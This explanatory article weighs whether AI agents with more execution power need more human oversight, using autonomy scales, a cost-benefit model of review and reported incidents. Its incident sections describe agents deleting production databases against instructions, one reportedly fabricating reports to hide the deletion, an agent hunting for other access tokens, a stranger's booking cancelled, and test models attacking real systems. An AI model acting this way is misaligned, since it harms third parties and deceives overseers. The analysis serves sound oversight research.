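# Do more powerful AI agents need more human oversight?

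## What execution power and human oversight mean

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment system. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can edit files, send messages or move money itself. Human oversight is people's ability to understand, direct, stop and correct what an agent does, before, during or after it acts. Developers, regulators and researchers disagree about how much oversight agents need, and the question has become more pressing as companies give agents wider permissions and leave them to work for longer.

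Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but it lists some common features. Agents usually plan and act with a degree of independence, over several steps, to reach a goal that a user has set. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling other software.

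### An agent cleans up the cloud storage

Suppose an employee gives an agent one instruction: clean up the company's cloud storage, because the bill is too high. The company keeps its files with a cloud provider in "buckets", which are large named containers. The AI model inside the agent only produces text. A program around it turns some of that text into tool calls, meaning commands to other software, and feeds the results back to the model. The run might go like this:

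1. Plan: the model writes out its steps, which are to list the buckets, find the ones nobody uses and delete them.
2. Tool call: the agent requests a list of every bucket, with its size and the date someone last opened it.
3. Result: the provider's software returns the list. Nobody has opened forty of the buckets for over a year.
4. Next step: the model reads the list and issues a command to delete the forty.

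The cycle repeats until the model marks the task complete. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes the same loop in long coding runs, with stages for checking and repairing the work.

Suppose one of the forty buckets holds the only copy of invoices that the company must keep for tax auditors. Nobody opens it until an audit. The agent has followed a plausible reading of a vague instruction, and the invoices are gone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case with program code, adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

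In the storage run, the employee could have limited beforehand what the agent's account could delete, read the plan, looked at the forty names before the deletion, or stopped the run partway through. Afterwards, someone could read the log and try to restore the files. Luo and Leon-Garcia use the term "human-in-the-loop checkpoint" for a point where the software itself pauses the run to get permission, clarification or other input.

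### The four parts of execution power

Execution power is how much an agent can change in the world before a person steps in. It depends on what the agent is permitted to do, how fast it acts, how long it runs unsupervised and how hard its actions are to undo.

Permissions determine which systems an agent can reach and whether it can change them or only read them. With a read-only key, the storage agent can list buckets but can't change or delete them. An agent's actual permissions can differ from the intended ones, though. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent used an access token that was meant for a limited function but gave access to much of the company's cloud infrastructure.

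How fast an agent acts determines whether a person can react. An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). An employee watching the screen would have had little chance to stop it. A person can usefully intervene in an action that fast only before it starts.

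The length of an unsupervised run also matters because an early mistake carries forward. If the storage agent wrongly concludes at the start that "unopened" means "unneeded", every later step builds on that error until somebody checks. Anthropic found that the median run in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, although the longest runs were getting longer. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a 25-hour run by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

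How hard an action is to undo depends heavily on the agent's surroundings. If the provider keeps deleted buckets for thirty days, the invoices in them can be recovered. PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups* notes that the PocketOS incident ended well because the cloud provider stepped in. Another agent deleted DataTalks.Club's production database while trying to remove duplicates, and the cloud provider restored the data within 24 hours. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* notes that the owner then added backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, but didn't change the agent. These fixes reduced the agent's execution power.

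Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from its customers' agents were actions that could not be undone, such as emailing a customer. The figure is rough because the company used Claude to classify the calls and often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test. It also doesn't measure how much harm each action could do. An agent that read a thousand harmless files and permanently deleted one archive would have an even lower percentage.

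The nearest published idea to execution power is "efficacy", which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* as an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal impact on it. They grade efficacy from 0 to 5 by combining how much the agent can change with the kind of environment it works in (simulated, physical, or "mediated", where the agent affects the world only through people). The cloud storage agent is hard to place on this scale because it needs no human intermediary but doesn't act on physical objects, and its deletions may be as final as a physical act. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest speed, scale and reversibility as further dimensions, and these seem to matter more for software agents than whether the environment is physical.

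### Why capability is something else

Capability is how well a model can do a task. A highly capable model with a read-only key can describe a company's storage perfectly but can't delete any of it, so it has little execution power. A much weaker model with administrator rights can empty the account with one command, and its lower capability makes that more likely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the general point that the same model's profile can vary hugely with the tools and environment people give it.

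In practice, a model's capability and its execution power tend to rise together, because people trust capable models with more. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine. A capable agent may also widen its own access. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that met a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The distinction between capability and execution power still matters for policy, because a company can quickly cut an agent's permissions without changing the model.

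### Forms of oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms people use to monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. These mechanisms differ mainly in when the person acts.

Confirmation is a person's approval of a specific action or plan before the agent carries it out. In the strictest form, the employee approves every tool call. Claude Code long worked roughly this way, asking before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that an automated check now handles these decisions by default on most subscription plans. An automated check is software that allows or blocks an action in place of a person. Many products let users set permissions for each type of action. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists the options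 as always allow, needs approval and block. The storage company could let the agent list buckets freely and require approval for each deletion.

Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, but the employee then approves only a description of the agent's actions. "Delete buckets unused for a year" sounds sensible but does not mention the invoices. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do. This shortcut fails whenever the agent departs from the plan.

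Under a third arrangement, the agent proceeds while a person watches and can interrupt. Anthropic found signs that people move towards this arrangement as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, with experienced users still paying attention. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may instead interrupt more because they take on harder tasks that need more correction.

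People can also review an agent's actions afterwards. This requires traceability, which means keeping records from which someone can establish what the agent did, on whose authority and with what effect. A list of deleted buckets alone would not be enough. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and that organisations record whether it acted independently or for a particular user. They should also record who delegated which powers to it. Keeping records would not prevent the invoices from being deleted, but people could use them to find out quickly which bucket to restore and who authorised the agent to delete it.

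Products differ widely in which of these forms they offer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. The documentation described a way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of them, detailed records of its actions for 10, and a mode for watching critical actions live for 5. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented way to stop them. The researchers did not test the products, so some may have features that their documentation omits.

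### A scale of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a widely used scale for AI agents and defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Each level is named after the user's role. The last column applies the scale to the storage example.

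| Level | User's role | What the user can do | The storage agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | Reports bucket sizes when the employee asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, shares the tasks, takes over at any time | Sorts the marketing files while the employee sorts the finance files |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but cannot take over directly | Leads the work and asks which departments still need old files |
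| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and resolves blockers | Works alone and asks only before deleting |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and holds an emergency off-switch | Deletes the buckets and logs the deletions |

Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, because a developer can build the same model with the same tools to run at any of the five levels. Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to real products and placed browser agents at levels 4 and 5. They placed business agents at level 1 or 2 while a customer sets them up, and often at levels 3 to 5 once they are running. The same label can mean different things on different scales. The "consultant" is the user on this scale, but the AI on an older one that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares with it.

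The scale measures neither execution power nor human attention. A level 5 agent inside a sealed test environment can do little damage, and Feng and colleagues accept that such isolation may justify building one. An employee who clicks "approve" without reading the bucket names still counts as an approver at level 4, and Feng and colleagues leave open how designers can prevent such rubber-stamping.

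### The two positions

People who want more confirmation and traceability as agents gain execution power argue roughly as follows.

- Premise: the more execution power an agent has, the more harm one mistaken action can do before anyone responds.
- Premise: agents sometimes misread what people want, and no test before deployment can cover every sequence of actions they might take.
- Premise: a person who must confirm consequential actions will stop some of these mistakes, and good records help people repair the rest and establish responsibility.
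- Conclusion: as execution power grows, people should confirm an agent's consequential actions and be able to trace all of its actions.

Part of this argument is now widely accepted. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Anthropic, which sells agents, accepts in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that less oversight leaves more room for an agent to misread its user. The disagreement is over the premise about human confirmation.

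The opposing argument starts from the people doing the checking.

- Premise: agents produce more actions, and produce them faster, than people can properly check.
- Premise: people who face a long stream of mostly harmless requests stop reading them.
- Premise: review costs time, so organisations that drop it gain an advantage over those that keep it.
- Conclusion: a rule that people must review agents' actions will add little safety and will not last, so safety has to come mainly from other sources, such as automated checks and limits set in advance.

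Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* states the first of these premises from a vendor's perspective: once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck. IMDA, a regulator that doesn't sell agents, also calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. But it still wants human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, so it accepts part of each argument. IMDA updated its framework in May 2026, adding case studies and further practices on people's tendency to over-trust automation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

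### Three separate questions

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly answer different questions. The first is whether more oversight is needed, which depends on whether a competent, attentive check before the deletion would prevent enough harm to justify the delay. The second is whether people can provide such a check. The employee may have forty bucket names on the screen, ten other agents waiting and no idea what the finance department keeps for auditors. The third is whether oversight will last under competitive pressure. A manager who believes the approval step works may still switch it off if a rival's agents run all night without one.

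Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Mitchell and colleagues hold that effective human oversight is critical for agents, but that current agents wear down the skills and attention it requires. They conclude that developers and employers must design for the overseer's limits. Anthropic objects to mandatory approval of every action, arguing that such rules create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, but it still wants people in a position to intervene when it matters. Its objection concerns which form of oversight people can supply. Anthropic also remarks in *How we contain Claude across products* that not deploying agents means giving up more as their abilities grow. That remark belongs to the question about competition. It helps explain why companies grant agents wide access, but has no bearing on whether an employee would have noticed the invoices.

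## Why more execution power can make a human check more valuable

We can largely calculate whether a competent check prevents enough harm to justify the time and delay it adds. Suppose an agent takes n actions a day, each with a chance p of being harmful, and a harmful action causes an average loss of L. The average harm per day is then n × p × L. A person who checks actions stops a share q of the harmful ones (the catch rate), and each check adds time and delay valued at c, in the same units as L. A check is worthwhile when q × p × L is greater than c.

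### A thousand actions a day

If an agent performs 1,000 actions a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful and costs the company $10,000, the expected loss is $1,000 a day. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour and spends thirty seconds on each action would need more than eight hours to check a day's actions, at a cost of $500. The review would save money only if it caught more than half of the harmful actions.

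The company could instead send the reviewer only the riskiest 2% of actions, with five minutes for each. Reviewing those 20 actions at $5 each would cost $100 a day. If they carry 80% of the expected harm and the reviewer catches 60% of it, the review prevents $480 of expected harm a day. The other 980 actions carry only about 20 cents of expected harm each, so reviewing them at 50 cents each would lose money even if the reviewer never missed anything.

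The saving depends on the company knowing which actions are risky. Twenty actions picked at random would account for 2% of the harm, so reviewing them would save $12 but still cost $100. To break even, the 20 chosen actions have to account for about 17% of the harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a rough sorting, in which automated policy handles low-risk, reversible actions and people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence.

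The saving also depends on the assumed 60% catch rate, which a reviewer might achieve on 20 actions a day but not on 1,000. If the rate fell to 40% under full review, the company would pay $500 a day to prevent $400 of harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose reliability falls as requests accumulate, so the best threshold for asking a person depends on how often the system has already asked.

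Reviewers who edit an agent's work can also introduce errors by changing something that was correct. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, under which review is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of an error by more than c/L. When reviewers only remove errors, this is the same condition as q × p × L > c. Suppose instead that a reviewer catches 60% of the agent's harmful errors but introduces a new one, equally costly, in every 20,000 actions. The new errors cancel five-sixths of the benefit, and each 50-cent review prevents a net 10 cents of harm.

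### Ten times the execution power

If the agent's execution power grows, it might work faster and for longer, raising n tenfold, and its wider permissions might raise L tenfold. If the model has also improved, p might fall to a tenth of its earlier value.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day (n) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that an action is harmful (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
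| Loss from a harmful action (L) | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected harm a day (n × p × L) | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected harm per action (p × L) | $1 | $1 |
| Cost of reviewing every action | $500 | $5,000 |
| Catch rate needed to break even | 50% | 50% |

Total harm is ten times higher, but the case for checking any one action is as strong as before. The argument that more powerful agents need more confirmation therefore has a gap: a mistake can do more harm here, but it doesn't follow that people should confirm a larger share of actions. The case for checking an action gets stronger only if the loss from a mistake, L, grows faster than the probability of a mistake, p, falls. If the model had not improved, each action would carry $10 of expected harm, and a 50-cent review would be worth its cost if it caught more than 5% of mistakes.

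The higher total loss does justify spending more on safety overall, especially measures whose cost doesn't depend on the number of actions. Suppose a backup system costs $2,000 a day and halves every loss. It would save only $500 a day at first, but $5,000 a day once the number of actions has grown. The cost of human review grows with the number of actions. Checking the riskiest 2% still returns $4.80 for every dollar, but it now takes nearly 17 hours of careful reading a day instead of 100 minutes.

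The cost of a check may rise as well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result rises because feedback takes longer and qualified experts are scarce. In the example, if the cost of a review rose from 50 cents to $1.50, reviewing everything would lose money at any catch rate. So whether a check is worth its cost depends more on the kind of loss at stake than on an increase in execution power alone.

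### Losses that nobody can undo

The storage agent could delete one neglected archive, which would save $300 in future fees. There is a 1% chance that the archive holds the only copy of the invoices, and losing those would cost $20,000. The expected loss is $200, so deleting the archive is, on average, $100 better than keeping it forever.

But the employee can also ask the finance department and decide next week. In 99 cases out of 100, nobody needs the archive, so the company deletes it and saves $300. In the remaining case, it keeps the invoices. The average gain is $297 instead of $100. An extra week of storage costs about $3, so asking first is worth about $194, less the cost of the time it takes to ask.

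The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out this reasoning for land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considered activities with uncertain environmental costs, such as developing a natural area. A developer can build on preserved land later, but nobody can fully restore the land after building on it. Someone who ignores the chance to learn more about the costs will therefore undervalue preservation. The gain from keeping the choice open is the option value, which Arrow and Fisher called "quasi-option value."

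Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic model in two periods. If a decision-maker waits, the uncertainty disappears before the second period and they choose whichever option has turned out better. If they must decide now, they can only choose the option that is better on average. Option value is the difference:

E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete])

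Here E means the average over the possible states of the world, and in the archive example the difference is $297 − $100 = $197. The difference can never be negative, because a person who learns the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Waiting was better even though deletion had a positive expected value. Traeger (2013) derives the same possibility for irreversible decisions in general in *What's the Option?*.

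Option value is already counted in q × p × L and shouldn't be added to it. In the archive example, a perfect check avoids an expected loss of $200, and the $197 is that figure minus the $3 of expected savings the company gives up by sometimes keeping the archive. Irreversibility changes when the check has to happen. If an action is easy to undo, the company can let the agent act and restore the files if anyone complains. When an action is hard to undo, the company has to learn whether it's a mistake beforehand, which is a reason to require confirmation as well as good records.

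Reversibility also has a time limit. Keeping deleted buckets for thirty days won't save the invoices if the next audit is a year away, so for the audit, the deletion is irreversible from the start. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) treats irreversible damage to lakes as the extreme case of slow recovery. Agents' mistakes seem to fall along a similar range of recovery times, with a database that takes thirty hours to restore somewhere in the middle.

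Waiting is worth something only if it brings information, a condition that advocates of confirmation can easily overlook. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. An employee who looks at a bucket name for five seconds, learns nothing about its contents and clicks "approve" has delayed the action without gaining any option value. Using the same pause to ask the finance department would have a large option value.

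Sometimes waiting is the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann study a case in which an authority that delays pollution controls may let an ecosystem pass the point of recovery. Similarly, if a security agent must get approval before it locks a compromised account, the intruder may copy the files while the request is pending. A rule that always requires confirmation would favor the irreversible choice in such cases.

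It is unclear how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right. In a small survey about water quality at an Iowa lake, by contrast, the loss from committing early was more than 75% of people's average willingness to pay. There seem to be no comparable estimates for agents. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the general policy as giving something up to keep flexibility while new information arrives. For agents, this can mean anything from asking a colleague one question that settles the matter to having an expert spend a day reconstructing what the agent was doing.

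### Rare disasters and shared faults

A thousand small losses and one enormous loss can have the same expected harm but affect a company very differently. Suppose a harmful action costs $10 million instead of $10,000, but only 1 in 10 million actions is harmful. The expected harm is still $1 per action, and at 1,000 actions a day, the company can expect a harmful action about once every 27 years. But if the company has $2 million in assets, the first such loss would bankrupt it.

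Its customers and creditors would bear the other $8 million. The company's own expected loss is only 20 cents per action, so its managers would see a 50-cent review as a waste of money. Counting everyone's losses, the expected loss is $1 per action, and the same review is worth its cost at any catch rate above 50%. Rare, very large losses thus make a check more valuable to society while leaving the company with too little reason to make one.

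Many copies of an agent can also share one fault. For example, a developer might send the same new clean-up instruction to 1,000 copies, each run by a different customer. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the instruction is faulty and makes every copy destroy $10,000 worth of data, the expected harm is $1,000. That is the same as if the copies failed independently, but the harm would come as a single $10 million disaster. A person who checks the first copy's run before the others start could prevent all of it. If that $5 check catches the fault 60% of the time, it saves $600 on average, compared with 60 cents if the faults were independent.

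The other copies have to wait while one is checked, and somebody needs to be able to stop them all. If a thousand copies of an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds start together, there is little time to stop them. The calculation also supports checking one copy carefully rather than a thousand quickly. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) reach a related result in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In their model, it is best to review every action if the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. Reviewing only some actions becomes the best policy once errors can spread from one action to the next.

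### The case against fully autonomous agents

The best-known argument that risk grows with autonomy is qualitative. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more control a user cedes to an agent, the more risks to people arise. The paper, whose authors all worked at the AI company Hugging Face at the time, grades agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model determines. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels, the model chooses between paths, picks tools and their inputs, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth and highest level, it writes and runs new code.

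"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" draws on claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorts the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency. The paper finds that as autonomy increases, safety, security and privacy risks grow, and so do the effects of inaccuracy. For assistance, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability, it finds that more autonomy could bring both more benefit and more risk.

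Guardrails cover the situations that people thought of, but an agent with more freedom can create processes outside them, and steps that are safe separately may combine into something harmful. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can block, say, all communication with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may open a route that no developer foresaw. In the formula, L then has no clear upper limit, and nobody can estimate p with confidence. Feng and colleagues likewise report the view that harms from autonomous AI are more important and harder to anticipate.

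This is a good argument that the range of possible harm widens as people give up control. It isn't evidence that expected harm per action rises, because Mitchell and colleagues didn't measure how often agents fail or how much harm the failures did. They also counted what sources said about agents in 2024 and early 2025, when few agents had done much unsupervised work.

The scope of the proposed ban is also uncertain. The paper's text defines full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels mentions only creating and executing new code. An ordinary coding agent in a sealed test environment is therefore fully autonomous under the table's definition but not under the text's. The text's definition is easier to defend because the sealed environment limits the damage the agent can do.

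Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. They argue that people should keep some control even if full autonomy could offset human error, or if a fully autonomous general intelligence could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. A human check is worth most when, as in this case, the possible loss is immense and irreversible and the people checking have an independent source of information. The example is little help in deciding whether a person should approve minor actions, such as an agent renaming a file.

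### If agents make fewer mistakes

One objection is that better agents err less and so need less checking. The formula supports this, because if p falls tenfold and nothing else changes, each check prevents a tenth as much harm. Suppose an agent sorts files, cannot delete them and can cause at most $100 of damage. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the expected harm per action is a tenth of a cent, too little to justify even one second of a person's time. The objection can be stronger when people edit the agent's work, because review makes the agent less safe if reviewers introduce errors more often than the agent makes them.

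This reasoning is the basis for graduated autonomy, in which people relax approval requirements step by step as an agent proves reliable. But it assumes that L stays roughly the same, and people tend to trust a more reliable agent with more, as Anthropic has done with Claude. If an agent makes a tenth as many mistakes but its owner lets it put twenty times as much at risk, checking each action becomes twice as valuable.

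The lower error rate also has to hold where the agent is used. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office. It lost money at first, partly by selling metal cubes below cost, but did much better with newer models and a second agent acting as chief executive. When the same system was then tried in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These were 2025 models, and current ones may well do better, but the system's good record in Anthropic's office did not predict how it would do at the newspaper. Attackers can create an even larger difference in error rates, since an agent that rarely errs in ordinary use may fail almost every time once someone finds the right malicious instruction.

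Someone must also be able to tell that p has fallen. Lonkar proves that even when no errors have been observed, the upper bound on the true error rate stays above zero. By a standard rule of thumb, the bound at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of independent trials. After a month of 1,000 actions a day without an error, the true rate could still be 1 in 10,000. That may be good enough if an error costs $100. If it costs $10 million, the company can't rule out an expected loss of $1,000 per action, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take about 82 error-free years at the same pace. So error rates can justify dropping checks on frequent actions whose errors cost little long before they can justify it for rare actions whose errors would be disastrous.

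A capable agent could decide for itself when to ask a person. In the model of *Act or Escalate?* (2026), it should ask when its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of the person's time to the cost of an error. For a $5 check, that threshold is 99.95% if an error would lose $10,000 and 99.995% if it would lose $100,000. The model assumes that the person is always right, which makes asking look better than it is. It also shows that a lower error rate isn't enough, because any systematic bias in the agent's estimate of its own reliability raises the expected cost. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time but estimates 99.99% would never ask about the $10,000 decision, although it should ask every time.

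Lower error rates can also make people worse at checking. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review is rational even for someone who means to be careful. In their 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues connect the decline in overseers' skills to the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators become less able to step in as a system becomes able to do more. They use this decline to argue against the claim that better-aligned models will make oversight obsolete, but it also partly supports that claim, because a lower catch rate reduces the value of a check in the formula. If p falls tenfold and the catch rate drops from 60% to 30%, a check is worth a twentieth of what it was.

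## What agents have done when no person checked them

A confirmation request prevents harm only if the person reading it can see that something is wrong. In some incidents from 2025 and 2026, the user would almost certainly have refused if the agent had asked. In others, the request would have looked fine because the damage fell on something it didn't mention. In the most serious incidents, the people running the agent had misconfigured its environment without realizing it, so they would have judged any request using the same false information as the agent.

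### Actions the user would have refused

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an app it was building for Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. Lemkin described the incident in a series of posts on X. He had been working with the agent for nine days, according to a *Fast Company* article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, and both the app and its database ran on Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change.

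Lemkin had also told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to a story in *The Register* that the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* reproduces. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent admitted ignoring a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". But these orders were only text in the agent's instructions, and Replit's software evidently let the agent act without waiting for an answer. If the software had paused the agent before every change to the live database, Lemkin would have seen a destructive command during a freeze and surely refused it. This is good evidence that software should enforce confirmation rather than rely on the agent to follow an instruction to ask.

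The deletion was reversible, although the agent told Lemkin it wasn't. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The engineer Jack Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back. Lemkin also said the agent had fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion. An agent's account of its mistake is therefore a poor guide to fixing it, and investigators need records that the agent can't write or edit.

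A year later, Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of Australia's ABC News reported on a man named Andrew, who had asked an agent to book his gym classes. He used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects an AI model to a person's apps and accounts, with Claude as the model. The agent had Andrew's access to the gym's booking system, which didn't check whether a reservation belonged to the person cancelling it. The agent cancelled a stranger's place at the top of a waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third.

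Andrew told the agent to put the stranger back, but it couldn't. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the system did check identity when someone joined a list, so the stranger would have had to rejoin at the back. Apparently nobody told the stranger. The harm was small, but the person harmed had never agreed to deal with an agent.

Accounts differ on whether the cancellation came before or after Andrew asked if the agent could move him up the list. The Next Web reports that it came before, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, report that it came after. If he asked first, he was asking for something the gym didn't offer, and some of the responsibility is his. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age notes that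 many readers doubted his story. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, took it seriously enough to issue advice, recommending that people review and approve agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other users.

Andrew would probably have refused a request to "cancel another member's place", since he tried to undo the cancellation. But the agent described its action as a test of the booking system and identified the stranger only by a long string of characters. If it had asked to "test the cancellation function", he might well have agreed. A request for approval has to state in plain words what will happen and to whom. The agent removed the stranger without asking, but when Andrew later had it report the flaw to the booking software's provider, it drafted a harmless email and waited for his approval before sending it.

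### Harm that the request would not have shown

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several teams' programming tools reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Someone asked to approve "delete a 9,100 MB file to free up space" would have had no reason to refuse unless they knew about the other team. The agent that deleted DataTalks.Club's database was trying to remove duplicates, which also sounds harmless.

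As with the invoices in the storage example, a pause helps only if someone checks what depends on the file. Software could help by listing the file's recent users next to the request. Without that information, asking a person mostly shifts the blame to them.

Records are more useful here, because the affected team will eventually notice that its file is gone and can look up why. But the team still needs a copy to restore, so backups and a short delay before permanent deletion may protect shared files better than another approval step.

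### Tests that were supposed to be sealed off

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In August, the company found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed.

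All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. The models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models.

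| Model | How it came to attack real systems | What it did there | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It tried to reach its target through a public software repository | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one | Copied user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
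| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into neighbouring systems and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target and could not abort the task | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its budget of text |

Some of the harm was reversible. The repository removed the package within about an hour, and the affected companies can replace stolen passwords, but nobody can take back the copied personal data. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 mistook the same company for the target.

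In July, Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as intended. But by September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its later assessment identifies two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

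The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run in isolation, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also restarted the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it went ahead just as often. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

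Opus 4.7 recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It acted against the company's system in about 69% of reruns. When Anthropic added a notice to the system saying access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and most of those reruns involved reading rather than changing things. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

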